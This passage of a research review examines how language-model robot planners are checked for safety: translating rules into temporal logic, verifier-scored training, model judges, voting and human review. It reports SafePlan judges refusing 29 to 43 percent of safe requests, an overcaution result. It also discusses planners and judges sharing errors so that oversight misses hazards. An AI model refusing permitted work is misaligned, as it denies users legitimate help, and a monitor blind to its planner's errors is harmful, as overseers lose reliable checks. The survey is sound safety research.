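CaStL's constraints cover prohibitions and simple orders of events, but not everything temporal logic can express, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. So far, no single language handles deadlines, repeated visits and large numbers of objects equally well.

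### A correct plan for the wrong task

Suppose that in the two-room hospital, the language model's translation omits the ordering required by "after" and gives F pharmacy ∧ F ward. The planner then finds a 4-metre route through the ward to the pharmacy and can prove that no shorter route satisfies the formula. The robot enters the ward too early, even though every part of the system after the translation worked correctly.

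Such mistakes can do more harm when a solver makes the plan than when a language model plans directly from the sentence. The language model may go to the pharmacy first because people usually do things in the order they mention them. The solver looks for the shortest path that satisfies the formula, so it takes any shortcut that a gap in the formula permits. Quartey gives an example of a gap that is easy to miss. The formula F(kitchen ∧ F fridge) seems to mean "go to the kitchen and then to the fridge", but a robot can also satisfy it by standing in one spot that counts as both.

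The solver also depends more on the formula than the Safety Chip's planner does. In the Safety Chip, the formula contains only the safety rules, and the planner still works from the user's own words even if the formula is wrong. A solver has only the formula to describe what the user wants, so a translation error can produce a plan for the wrong task. Matching a name to the wrong place can do the same. If a city has two identical coffee shops, Lang2LTL picks one at random, so the robot's route may provably satisfy the formula but lead to the wrong shop.

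Quartey replies that users can at least inspect these errors. Before planning, LIMP lists the objects it has extracted from the instruction and asks the user whether the list is right. It then presents the steps of the task in English, such as being near the whiteboard in front of the plush toy without having released the toy yet. A fixed program, not a language model, produces these sentences from the automaton, so they reflect any error in the formula. If the user objects, the language model uses the correction to write a new formula. The user can also view in 3D where LIMP has located each object, but can't correct those locations.

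This is an advantage over a plan that comes straight from a language model, because the user can check the interpretation separately from the route. The user also doesn't have to read LTL, which even experts often misread. But the sentences describe one sequence of steps that satisfies the formula, and the formula may permit others. If the model has left out a prohibition, the user has to notice its absence from a list in which every item looks right. Quartey reports that corrections raised the success rate of plans within a few exchanges, but the percentages in the table above come from LIMP's first attempts, without help from users.

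Translated instructions also take more work to inspect than standing rules. An expert can approve a hospital's safety rules once, but somebody has to read a new formula for every errand. A hospital could have a program join the approved rules to each translated instruction with "and". A mistranslated errand might still send the robot to the wrong room, but the solver would reject any route that broke an approved rule.

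## Training planners on verification results and using model judges

The systems described so far all check a plan against logical rules when the robot needs it. Two other approaches rely less on such checks. In one, a verifier scores plans during training so that the planner learns to write plans that pass. In the other, a second language model reads the plan and judges in plain language whether it is dangerous.

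### Scoring plans with a verifier

SELP also trained its planner on plans that satisfied a formula, but mainly for speed. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains for compliance with rules, using models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Its tasks come from four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects with two grippers, and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. The rules are in PDDL3, which adds temporal constraints to the planning language PDDL.

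Each training example starts with a conventional planner solving a task without rules. A program then adds a rule that this plan breaks, such as that the robot must tighten nut 1 before nut 2. This rule has the same form as the hospital's sign-in rule. The planner looks for another plan, and the researchers keep the example only if a verifier confirms that the first plan breaks the rule and the new one satisfies it. If the first plan usually satisfied the rule, a model could ignore the rules and still match most of its examples.

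The language model first learns to reproduce the verified plans. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, where it writes four plans for each task and the verifier scores them. This training makes the plans with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

| Verifier's result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is unreadable or names unknown actions or objects | −1 |
| An action's preconditions do not hold | −0.9 to −0.7 |
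| The plan can run but breaks a safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| The plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| The plan is safe and reaches the goal | 1 |

The reward's position within each range depends on the plan's progress toward the goal. A conventional planner finds the shortest distance to the goal from the start (d₀) and from the point where the plan failed (d₁). Progress is (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁), which runs from −1 to 1. If the start is 10 steps from the goal and the plan breaks a rule 4 steps from the goal, progress is 6/14 ≈ 0.43 and the reward is −0.6 + 0.2 × (1.43 / 2) ≈ −0.46.

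Because the ranges don't overlap, a plan that breaks a rule just before reaching the goal still scores lower than a safe plan that makes no progress. If the reward added points for progress and subtracted points for violations, the model might learn that some violations are worth the penalty.

The ranking of the failures is debatable. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, used the same four domains but ranked safety violations below unmet preconditions. The reason given is that a violation breaks an explicit rule, while an unmet precondition is a misused action that may not be dangerous. Xu and colleagues rank unmet preconditions lower because a plan with one cannot run to the end, so the verifier has no complete trace to check against the rules.

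For its reward, *SafeGen-LLM* measures a plan's progress by dividing the step at which the first error occurs by the length of a known correct plan. Dividing by the length of the model's own plan would reward short, useless plans. For example, a two-step plan that fails at its second step would count as 100% progress, instead of the 20% it gets when the correct plan has ten steps.

### What the trained planners learned

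Xu and colleagues trained three open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 200 new problem prompts from the four domains. A plan succeeded if it could run, obeyed the rules and reached the goal.

| Model | Before training | After learning from verified plans | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
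| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |

These gains are weak evidence that the plans became safer. The verifier checks the rules only if a plan can run to the end, and it recorded safety violations in at most 1% of cases at every stage, including before training. Reinforcement learning helped mainly by reducing unmet preconditions, which fell from 36.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model.

Comparing training data for the same model shows more clearly that training taught it to change its plans in response to rules. After training on plans for tasks without rules, the model reached the goal in 35 of the 200 cases but broke a rule in 28 of those. After training on examples where the rule excluded the obvious plan, it reached the goal in 119 cases and broke a rule in one of them. When the rule made no difference in half of the training examples, it reached the goal in 112 cases and broke a rule in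 6 of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, given only a prompt, succeeded in 26.5% and 31.0% of cases. The test had models answer without writing out any reasoning, and most of the large models' failures were unmet preconditions, so the results don't show that the small models plan better in general. In a separate test by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 took about 100 seconds per problem and solved all 96 problems from two of the same domains, although the researchers had chosen them to be hard for conventional planners.

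In the *SafeGen-LLM* experiments, reinforcement learning reduced safety violations. Llama-8B's violation rate on the ferry tasks fell from 16% to 4%, and Qwen3-14B's ended between 0% and 2% in each domain. But Qwen3-14B had trained only on PDDL3. When it received the same problems in English, its average violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4%, reaching 8% in block stacking. *SLoSa* trains on both formats, and its smallest model performed similarly on each.

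A low violation rate doesn't guarantee that the next plan is safe. Each domain in *SafeGen-LLM* had 50 test problems, and a planner with no violations in 50 problems could still have a true rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. Even at 0.5%, a robot that makes 100 plans a day would break a rule every two days on average. The test problems also came from the domains used in training, so neither project shows that a planner will obey an unfamiliar kind of rule in a new workplace. If a hospital adds a rule, a checker can enforce it as soon as someone has approved the formula, but a trained planner might not follow it.

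Both teams therefore recommend using the trained planner with a verifier at run time. When Xu and colleagues used their smallest trained model to plan for a robot arm, the verifier rejected 11 of 30 plans, so the arm did not carry them out. The arm completed 14 of the 19 accepted plans and failed on the other five because of imprecise placement or limited reach.

Training reduces the number of attempts and tokens (short pieces of text) a planner uses when a verifier checks its plans. With up to three attempts per task, the trained Llama-8B needed an average of 1.5 attempts and about 1,800 tokens. The untrained model used 3 attempts and 5,200 tokens, and almost never produced an acceptable plan. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, the trained models typically took 16 to 22 seconds per plan and drew 18 to 26 watts.

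### Learning from verified robot programs

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, train a model to write robot programs instead of lists of actions. (This is a different group from the one that built the Safety Chip.) GPT-4o-mini receives a list of functions, such as one that reports whether a pedestrian is in view and one that makes the robot drive, and writes a Python program. An algorithm converts the program's loops and "if" statements into an automaton. A model checker then tests whether any sequence of sensor readings could make the program break a rule.

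In one example, the robot has to turn right at an intersection under the rule G(pedestrian → X ¬drive), which forbids driving in the step after it sees a pedestrian. One program checks for a pedestrian, stops if it finds one, and then drives without checking again. The model checker finds a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the robot stops. A few test drives could easily miss this case. Another program checks again before every movement and passes.

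Programs that pass all the rules become training examples, so nobody has to label them. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 100 examples in less than five minutes. On new driving tasks, they report that the probability of satisfying the rules rose by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. The 30 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is the average for two other robots with different functions and rules. That improvement suggests that some of what the model learned carries over to other robots, but the test used only one task per robot and 20 programs per task.

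On the driving tasks, putting one worked example in the prompt helped as much as the training did. The model may mainly have needed an example of a simple pattern, such as checking again before moving.

Another weakness of the selection is that the model checker tested only the safety rules, not whether the program did its task. An empty program would satisfy all three driving rules. *SLoSa*'s reward avoids this problem by giving a negative score to a safe plan that achieves nothing.

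### Combining verified programs

Model checking a long program can be expensive, so Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about joining short ones. A program P₁ followed by a program P₂ satisfies a safety specification if two conditions hold:

1. P₁ and P₂ each satisfy the specification on their own.
2. The hand-over is harmless. If a trace so far is not a bad prefix, adding the step where P₁ ends and the step where P₂ starts does not turn it into one.

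The result extends by induction to any number of programs in any order. A robot could keep a library of verified manoeuvres, such as going straight, turning left and making a U-turn, and combine them into a route without verifying it as a whole.

This works for every rule in the paper because each rule concerns a single step or two neighbouring steps. So any violation must occur inside one program or at the hand-over, and the two conditions cover both cases.

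However, the conditions are too weak for rules that depend on a longer history. For example, one Safety Chip rule says that a robot may visit the hallway at most three times. Suppose programs P₁ and P₂ each visit the hallway twice, and P₁ ends in the kitchen, where P₂ begins. Each program obeys the rule and the hand-over is harmless, but together they make four visits. The proof assumes that the second part of the trace is safe because P₂ is safe on its own, which ignores the visits P₁ has already made. A checker can avoid this error by carrying the automaton's state from one program to the next, as the Safety Chip does from one action to the next.

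### Asking another model whether a plan is safe

A verifier needs a formal rule, and many hazards don't have one. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to pass a cup of hot water to a two-year-old. A language model can recognise this hazard without a specific rule, as with the wet-floor sign mentioned earlier.

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system in which one model writes the plan and a second reviews it for hazards, such as a drone landing on a counter where a robot arm is still working. The planner then revises the plan based on the reviewer's comments. A program also converts some comments, such as that an arm must stay away from people, into constraints for the arm's controller, which changes the motion as little as possible to satisfy them.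 In a laboratory trial, the arm moved back when a person approached.

To measure the effect of the review, Khan and colleagues had another language model count safety violations under 15 criteria in plans for 40 tasks. With GPT-4o, the review reduced the count by 47%. They report a 77.5% reduction with DeepSeek-r1, but the baseline was GPT-4o without the review, so part of the reduction may come from changing the model.

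Even after the review, the judge counted about 18 violations per task in GPT-4o's plans, more than one for each step. Either the plans were still very dangerous or the judge objected to things most people would accept. Khan and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle this. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues treat using a model judge without independently established answers as a reason to rate a study at high risk of bias.

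Other safety models learn from experience instead of relying on general knowledge. In *Safe Planner* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a module trained in a simulator predicts danger and guides the language-model planner.

### Logic inside the prompt

*SafePlan* prompts a language model with logical rules in three layers, which cover society, the organisation and the individual. One rule forbids any action involving an item that is unsafe for the person receiving it. The model decides whether the item is unsafe and draws the conclusion itself, because no program evaluates the rules. *SafePlan* therefore looks more formal than SAFER but offers no stronger guarantee than any other model judge.

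Obi and colleagues compared *SafePlan* with an ordinary prompt on 621 requests with scene descriptions. They had classified 494 of the requests as unsafe and 127 as safe.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, ordinary prompt | Unsafe requests accepted, *SafePlan* | Safe requests accepted, ordinary prompt | Safe requests accepted, *SafePlan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.3% | 7.1% | 100% | 70.9% |
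| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 6.3% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.8% | 7.7% | 100% | 57.5% |

The judges became much better at refusing dangerous requests, but they also refused 29% to 43% of the safe ones, which would make a household robot frustrating to use. Newer models may distinguish safe from dangerous requests better than the old ones tested here. The experiment also doesn't show that logical notation helped, because the ordinary prompt lacked both the notation and the three layers of questions.

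With *SafePlan*, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 4.7% of the unsafe requests to handle objects but 28.9% (13 of 45) of the unsafe requests to assist people, a difference that an overall average doesn't show. A model judge should be most useful for requests to assist people, because the danger depends on the person and is hard to capture in a general formula.

*SafePlan* also has a model write conditions that a robot program must satisfy and then check the program against them. This prevented many crashes in 18 simulated tasks, but the tasks mostly tested whether programs used objects and skills that existed, which is closer to testing feasibility than safety.

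### An inspector that works from written rules

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (November 2026) proposes a store of reusable constraints, which gives the judge explicit rules to apply. The benchmark's store contains 93 rules in English. On new scenes, the small model that selects rules found only 37.5% of those that applied, so the system depends on a second model, a vision-language inspector, to supply the rest.

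The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the inspector and tested them on 390 samples from 30 new scenes. The inspectors correctly passed or failed plans in 90.0% to 97.7% of cases. This figure doesn't distinguish between passing an unsafe plan and failing a safe one, although the first error is much worse. But when an inspector rightly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected answer only 35.3% to 67.1% of the time. If three plans in a row fail inspection, the robot calls a person.

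The complete system did less well than the inspector's accuracy suggests. In one test, it started without training on the scenes and learned as it worked through five groups of ten. Human reviewers confirmed that the final plan was safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes, respectively. The last group may show some improvement, but ten scenes are too few to tell.

### Do judges miss what planners miss?

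Model judges often agree with people when given a reference answer. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), GPT-5 graded responses to robot-safety questions using the same reference answers as two human experts. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.87 and 0.86 on two sets. Replacing GPT-5 with judges from two other companies changed the measured accuracy of the tested models by at most 1.5 percentage points. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 for GPT-4o but still concludes that model judges are not the best method for safety-critical evaluation. GPT-4o sometimes focused on the wrong detail. For example, it treated a sponge in a microwave door as a different hazard from a tea towel in the same place.

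Without a reference answer, a judge has to find faults by itself. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four judge models found unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps in records of household tasks. Working with a planner over several rounds, the judges found between 62% and 90% of the faults. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it flagged a step, but it missed about a third of the faults. The faults in the study were mostly ordinary planning mistakes, so the rates could be different for safety hazards.

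For a robot, the important figure is how often the judge misses the planner's own mistakes:

P(an unsafe plan passes) = P(the planner writes an unsafe plan) × P(the judge misses it | the planner wrote it).

Suppose the planner writes an unsafe plan 10% of the time and the judge misses 10% of unsafe plans in a general test. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of all plans are unsafe but pass the judge. But if both models tend to overlook the same hazards, the judge might miss half of the planner's unsafe plans, which would raise that share to 5%.

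There is good reason to expect a model judge to share some of the planner's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. Khan and colleagues saw no such favouritism in SAFER and suggest that explicit safety criteria make judges more objective. But even an impartial judge can overlook a hazard that the planner overlooked.

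In the system with the store of constraints, different steps can share mistakes because GPT-5.5 describes the scene, writes the plan and reviews the inspector's corrections before they become training data. If GPT-5.5 doesn't detect a hazard, it may plan the dangerous step and then reject a correction that would have trained the inspector to detect it. Using a different company's model for the review would probably help, although the research on correlated errors suggests that the two models' mistakes would not be independent.

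Supporters of model judges can reply that a formal checker also can't detect violations of a rule it was never given. A planner trained on the checker's verdicts won't learn the missing rule from them either. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise model judges for lacking a rigorous definition of safety and evaluate robots with temporal logic instead. Their check of high-level plans can't detect a lit candle too close to paper because the plan doesn't contain exact positions, so they have to simulate the robot's movements to find the hazard.

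The reply holds for hazards that nobody has written down, but a formal checker's omissions are easier to fix than a judge's. Once someone adds the correct formula, the checker applies it to every later plan, however the user words the request. A judge given the same rule in its prompt may still fail to apply it. A robot could use both and act only when both accept the plan, but its owner would also have to put up with the judge's false alarms.

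## Where translation into logic goes wrong

A checker, mask or solver applies a formula exactly as written, so a mistake in translating the English rule reaches the robot. Researchers disagree about how far to trust a language model with the translation. Wu and colleagues report that SELP translated 98.0% of its drone commands correctly. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a system specifically for translation, and it got 27.8% right on requirements from thirteen technical fields. The two sets of sentences were very different, so both figures are probably sound. The mistakes behind the low figure fall into a few recurring kinds.

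### Five kinds of mistake

Sometimes the English itself is at fault. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Or suppose a hospital tells its robot: "When the nurse and the doctor are not in the ward, return to the dock." This has two readings:

- G((¬nurse ∧ ¬doctor) → F dock)
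- G(¬(nurse ∧ doctor) → F dock)

Under the first reading, the robot returns when both are away, but under the second it returns as soon as either leaves. A test set that Andresel and colleagues used contains a sentence of this form, with only the second reading marked correct.

Other sentences leave out information needed to translate them. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), by Ma, Wen and colleagues, an aerospace requirement says that a control system should adjust its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The translation used F (eventually), but the engineers meant X (in the next step), and nobody could have been sure of that from the sentence alone.

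A scope error occurs when a translation groups the parts of a clear sentence wrongly. "When the alarm sounds, stay in the dock until the all-clear" should become G(alarm → (dock U allclear)). Moving one bracket and dropping the G gives (alarm → dock) U allclear, which contains the same propositions but stops constraining the robot after the first all-clear, so the robot may ignore every later alarm. The formula also fails on any day without an all-clear, even if no alarm sounds.

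Confused operators are harder to spot, and the most important case for robots is "not A before B". As noted earlier, strong until also demands that B happen:

¬A U B ≡ (¬A W B) ∧ F B

If a hospital writes its sign-in rule as ¬ward U signed and sends the robot to fetch linen from the basement, the checker won't let the robot finish until a nurse has signed in at a ward the robot never visits. If the robot can make the condition after U true itself, the rule requires it to do so even when the task doesn't. For example, a solver given ¬black U orange would send a drone to the orange room even if the user had only asked for a photograph of the lobby.

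Published examples use both strong and weak until, often without comment. Wu and colleagues translate "Don't visit the black room before the orange room" with strong until, and the Safety Chip paper contains one example of each. Ma and colleagues list an example with weak until written out in full, as (c U a) ∨ G c, where the English sentence includes "or always c holds". But one of their reference formulas uses strong until for "unless". The requirement is that a spacecraft average the angles from two navigation modules unless it switches to one module or regains its GPS signal. The formula is false on a flight where both modules keep working and GPS never returns. A model that wrote weak until would have been marked wrong, though it would arguably have understood the requirement better.

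The opposite error makes a rule too weak. *CoT-TL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) translates an instruction to move to the purple room before moving to the red room as F(purple ∧ F red). A drone that flies to red, then purple, then red again satisfies this formula. If the user wanted the drone to stay out of the red room until it had visited the purple room, the formula also needs ¬red U purple.

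Permissions with exceptions are easy to mistranslate as a single "if … then". Take "the robot may open the cabinet, except at night", with a proposition *allowed* for having permission. The translation needs both G(¬night → allowed) and G(night → ¬allowed). The second clause is easy to leave out, but without it the robot could still have permission at night, because the left side of the first implication is then false and the implication is true whether or not *allowed* is. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, repeatedly found this mistake with one requirement, which allows a manual override except under two conditions.

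A formula can also have the right structure and the wrong propositions. Given "no request shall be granted", the small model that Andresel and colleagues tested wrote G(¬request), which forbids making requests rather than granting them. Models also invent proposition names that aren't on the list they were given, or create separate propositions for opposites. If a model writes the cabinet rule as G(open → F closed), the logic allows *open* and *closed* to be true at the same time, so somebody has to add a constraint that rules this out.

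Finally, a translation may drop a clause. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements is that only the user who started a call can talk and the others can only listen. Many of the formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Such a gap is easy to miss because the part of the rule that remains is correct.

### How common the mistakes are

The NeuroNL2LTL system first rewrites a requirement in a rigid intermediate English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q". A fixed program converts this to LTL, so any error of meaning must come from the first step. Another program then tries to repair formulas that it can't parse, that contradict themselves or that are true of every trace, and rejects those it can't repair.

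These checks caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas and passed the rest. Of all the wrong formulas, 8.7% were unreadable, 12.3% were contradictions and 7.4% were trivially true. The paper's tables disagree on how many outputs the checks rejected (14% or 21%), but on either figure only about a third of the formulas that passed were right. The checks don't test whether a formula matches what the hospital wanted, so ¬ward U signed, ¬ward W signed and even F ward all pass, since each is well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial.

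Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that passed. Of these, 41% had scope errors; 28% confused until, weak until and the related operator release; 17% had wrong, missing or invented propositions; and 9% failed to apply the supplied definitions. The remaining 5% had other errors.

The corpus is harder than most sets of robot rules. Some of its formulas have 22 levels of nesting, while the hospital's sign-in rule has three. General models from 2024 did even worse on the corpus than the trained system. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.4%.

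Newcomb and Ochoa's August 2026 study is a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect. They took 15 requirements from seven real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, with two examples in the prompt. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and found roughly a quarter wrong.

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
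| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The model defines propositions it doesn't use | 12 |
| A proposition is worded negatively | 8 |
| The formula implies something the requirement doesn't | 7 |
| An operator is misused | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

Syntax errors are now rare. Faulty propositions rank high among the errors partly because the models had to define their own propositions, whereas SELP and NeuroNL2LTL supply them. Some of these faults are stylistic, since a negatively worded proposition can still give a correct formula. The 23 formulas that can be true during a violation are the most serious errors, because a checker using them could approve unsafe plans.

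GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of translations correct on the first attempt, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%. All six models date from 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher, but it is unclear how much higher because the failures were concentrated in particular requirements. The models translated two requirements correctly in every attempt and three others in at least 97% of attempts, but they translated the override requirement correctly in only 17%.

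Ma and colleagues studied 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o, given no examples, translated 49 of them correctly (43.8%). It found 98.5% of the propositions, the facts a requirement mentions, but often combined them incorrectly, mostly by misjudging the timing or flattening nested conditions.

### Why navigation commands score above 95%

The high scores come from test sets with shorter sentences and few distinct formulas. Ma and colleagues compared their aerospace requirements with the academic test sets that most translation systems use. The aerospace sentences averaged 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 for the academic ones. Conditions were nested at least two deep in 63% of the aerospace requirements and 10% of the academic ones.

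In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025), English, Simon and colleagues used three sets of robot commands with thousands of differently worded sentences, but only 39, 142 and 188 distinct formulas once letters replace the place names. A model trained on such a set can do well by matching each sentence to a learned pattern. When they trained their system on two of the sets and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell sharply.

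| System | Easier or familiar sentences | Harder or unfamiliar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues' system | 99.1–99.9% (trained on all three sets) | 21.2–63.2% (tested on the set left out of training) |
| Lang2LTL, as retrained by Wu and colleagues | 94.0% (outdoor landmarks) | 10.8% (SELP's drone commands) |
| NL2TL with GPT-4o, as tested by Ma and colleagues | 96.0–96.5% (academic sets) | 65.2% (aerospace requirements) |

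The last row is the most informative because the method and the language model stayed the same. Scoring was even stricter on the academic sets, where a formula had to match the reference symbol for symbol.

SELP's 98.0% was measured on sentences similar to those in its training data, although its drone commands are complicated. Wu and colleagues generated the training and test formulas from the same kind of grammar and had language models paraphrase them into English. The result shows that the system can learn a demanding set of patterns, but not how it would handle a hospital's own safety manual, written by several people over the years and full of "unless" and "except".

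How well a robot's owner can expect translation to work depends on the rule. "Never enter the kitchen" is about as easy to translate as anything in the academic datasets, but a page of policy on controlled drugs looks more like the harder aerospace requirements.

### Grammar, intermediate steps and examples

One remedy is to force the model to follow the grammar of LTL, using the masking technique that SELP applies to plans. This reliably improves syntax, but its effect on meaning varies. Andresel and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on 70 requirements. The best of them, Qwen2.5-14B, got 68.5% right with a plain prompt. Adding the grammar to the prompt cut this to 34.2%, and enforcing it during decoding raised it to only 50.0%. The other three models followed the same pattern.

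*Seeing, Saying, Solving* reports nearly the reverse. With 20 examples in the prompt, the larger Gemma 3 27B got 86.0% right. Adding the grammar to the prompt raised this to 89.7%, while enforcing it lowered the score to 76.7%. Perhaps a grammar in the prompt interferes with a small model's translations when there are no examples of how to use it. Enforcement seems safer after fine-tuning. In NeuroNL2LTL, it raised accuracy from 25.3% to 27.8%. But a grammar can't prevent most of the mistakes described above, because they produce grammatical formulas.

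Splitting the task into steps helps more. Ma and colleagues have GPT-4o first find the overall condition of a requirement, then divide the rest into smaller and smaller clauses. This produces a tree, which a fixed program turns into LTL. The method raised the share of correct aerospace formulas from 43.8% to 88.4%. When the model produced the whole tree at once, only 58.9% of formulas were correct, so the gradual division matters as much as the tree. All 13 remaining errors came from vague or incomplete requirements.

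Retrieving similar translated sentences from a small collection to use as examples also helps. With the grammar still enforced, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 75.7% and the other three models' scores by between 33 and 44 percentage points. The benefit depends on how similar the examples are. On 36 difficult sentences from an earlier project, the best version of the system scored 75.0%, but only 50.0% after Andresel and colleagues removed the examples that matched a test sentence in form. Five of the 18 failures without those examples were plausible readings that the test set didn't accept.

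The examples can also determine how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence. When Andresel and colleagues changed the stored formula for "whenever a and b do not hold", the model's translations of similar sentences changed with it. A hospital could choose examples that follow its own conventions, such as using weak until for every "not before" rule. A mistake in a stored formula would also carry over to translations of similar sentences.

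### Voting among translations

SELP chooses its formula by a vote. A language model first explains and paraphrases the command 20 times. The fine-tuned translator then writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase, for a total of 200. A program groups the logically equivalent ones, and SELP chooses the formula with the largest group. In one example, after visiting A, the robot must visit B in the next step. One paraphrase omits "in the next step" and leads to F(A ∧ F B), but G(A → X B) has a larger group, so SELP chooses it.

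Grouping formulas by equivalence matters because a model can express the same meaning with many different formulas. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least likely to write the same formula twice. A vote that counted only identical formulas would have split its correct answers.

| Test set | One translation | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| SELP's drone commands | 88.4% | 98.0% |
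| SELP's robot-arm commands | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| Outdoor landmarks | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Simulated household (Cleanup World) | 91.0% | 96.0% |

Voting removed 83% of the errors on the drone commands but only about half on the last two sets, whose sentences came from people instead of a language model.

Wu and colleagues justify the method by arguing that voting gives high confidence whenever the model is right more than half the time. If the votes are independent, this is correct. Suppose each translation has a 60% chance of being right and there are 11 votes. The probability that at least six are right is

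Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75.

With 200 votes it would exceed 99%. The true figure could be higher, because the wrong answers may split into several groups, and the right answer can then win with less than half the votes.

But translations from one model aren't independent, because they come from the same training and the same sentence. If a model always translates 60% of sentences correctly and always makes the same mistake on each of the others, voting can't raise its accuracy above 60%. Voting can even lower the chance of a correct translation. If a model has a 40% chance of translating a particular sentence correctly and its wrong translations are all the same, a majority vote over 11 translations has only a 25% chance of being correct.

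SELP's own results show some of this dependence. Even with 200 votes, 2% of the drone commands came out wrong, so for those commands a wrong meaning was more common than the right one. If every command had an 88.4% chance of a correct translation each time, 200 independent votes would almost never fail. The override requirement is a more extreme case. Four of the six models got it wrong in all five attempts, so a vote among any one of those models' attempts could only have picked a wrong formula. Using several companies' models wouldn't have helped much there either.

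Paraphrasing the command first is worthwhile because it probably makes the votes less alike. It can't help when the model misinterprets the command itself, since most of the paraphrases will contain the same error. Voting therefore works well for occasional errors but poorly when the model regularly misinterprets a construction.

### Can people catch what the models miss?

Expert review raised the Safety Chip's safety rate to 100%, so people can evidently correct translations of short household rules. We have less reason to be confident that they can correct longer formulas, or judge whether a formula is safe rather than whether it matches a sentence.

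Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, could interpret STL specifications. Each person saw 30 specifications for a team in a capture-the-flag game and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they tended to be overconfident and were about as sure of their wrong answers as their right ones.

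Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. This is worrying because a safety reviewer with the same habit would pass many dangerous formulas along with most of the good ones.

The task was harder than an ordinary review because participants had no English sentence to compare with the formula and had to consider every possible plan. In tests by Greenman and colleagues, people made fewer mistakes putting a short formula into English than writing one. But a hospital ultimately needs the harder kind of review, because even a faithful translation keeps the faults of a badly written rule.

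Translating the formula back into English may not make it easier to check. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as indented English text and others as decision trees, and neither format was significantly better than the raw formula. One problem is that English blurs distinctions that matter. For example, ¬ward U signed becomes "the robot is not in the ward until a nurse has signed in", and few readers would notice that the formula also requires a nurse to sign in eventually. If a language model writes the explanation, it may also describe the intended rule rather than what the formula means. Newcomb and Ochoa found such explanations helpful for difficult formulas, but they were experts, and they did not test whether other people could use the explanations to find mistakes.

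Correcting small pieces of a formula has worked better. The interactive system nl2spec shows which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula and lets the user fix each one. According to figures that Andresel and colleagues reproduce, this raised accuracy on the 36 difficult sentences from 58.3% to 86.1% with Codex, an early OpenAI model, and from 47.2% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. Ma and colleagues draw their tree as a diagram, which engineers used to correct all 13 wrong aerospace formulas within ten minutes. This shows how quickly people can fix errors they have already found, but in practice an engineer would first have to find the 13 wrong formulas among all 112.

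Examples of behaviour may be the most promising aid for people who don't read logic. Andresel and colleagues mention a system called LLMon, which generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user traces that tell them apart. For the sign-in rule, a system could ask, "No nurse comes, and the robot waits outside all day. Has it broken the rule?" Anyone who works in the hospital can answer this, and the answer shows whether the rule needs U or W. A program can find such a trace, because testing whether two formulas are equivalent means searching for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. When SELP's vote is close, it could ask the user about a trace on which the two largest groups disagree. This wouldn't help with a mistake that all the translations share, because there would be no disagreement to show.

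### What would settle the dispute

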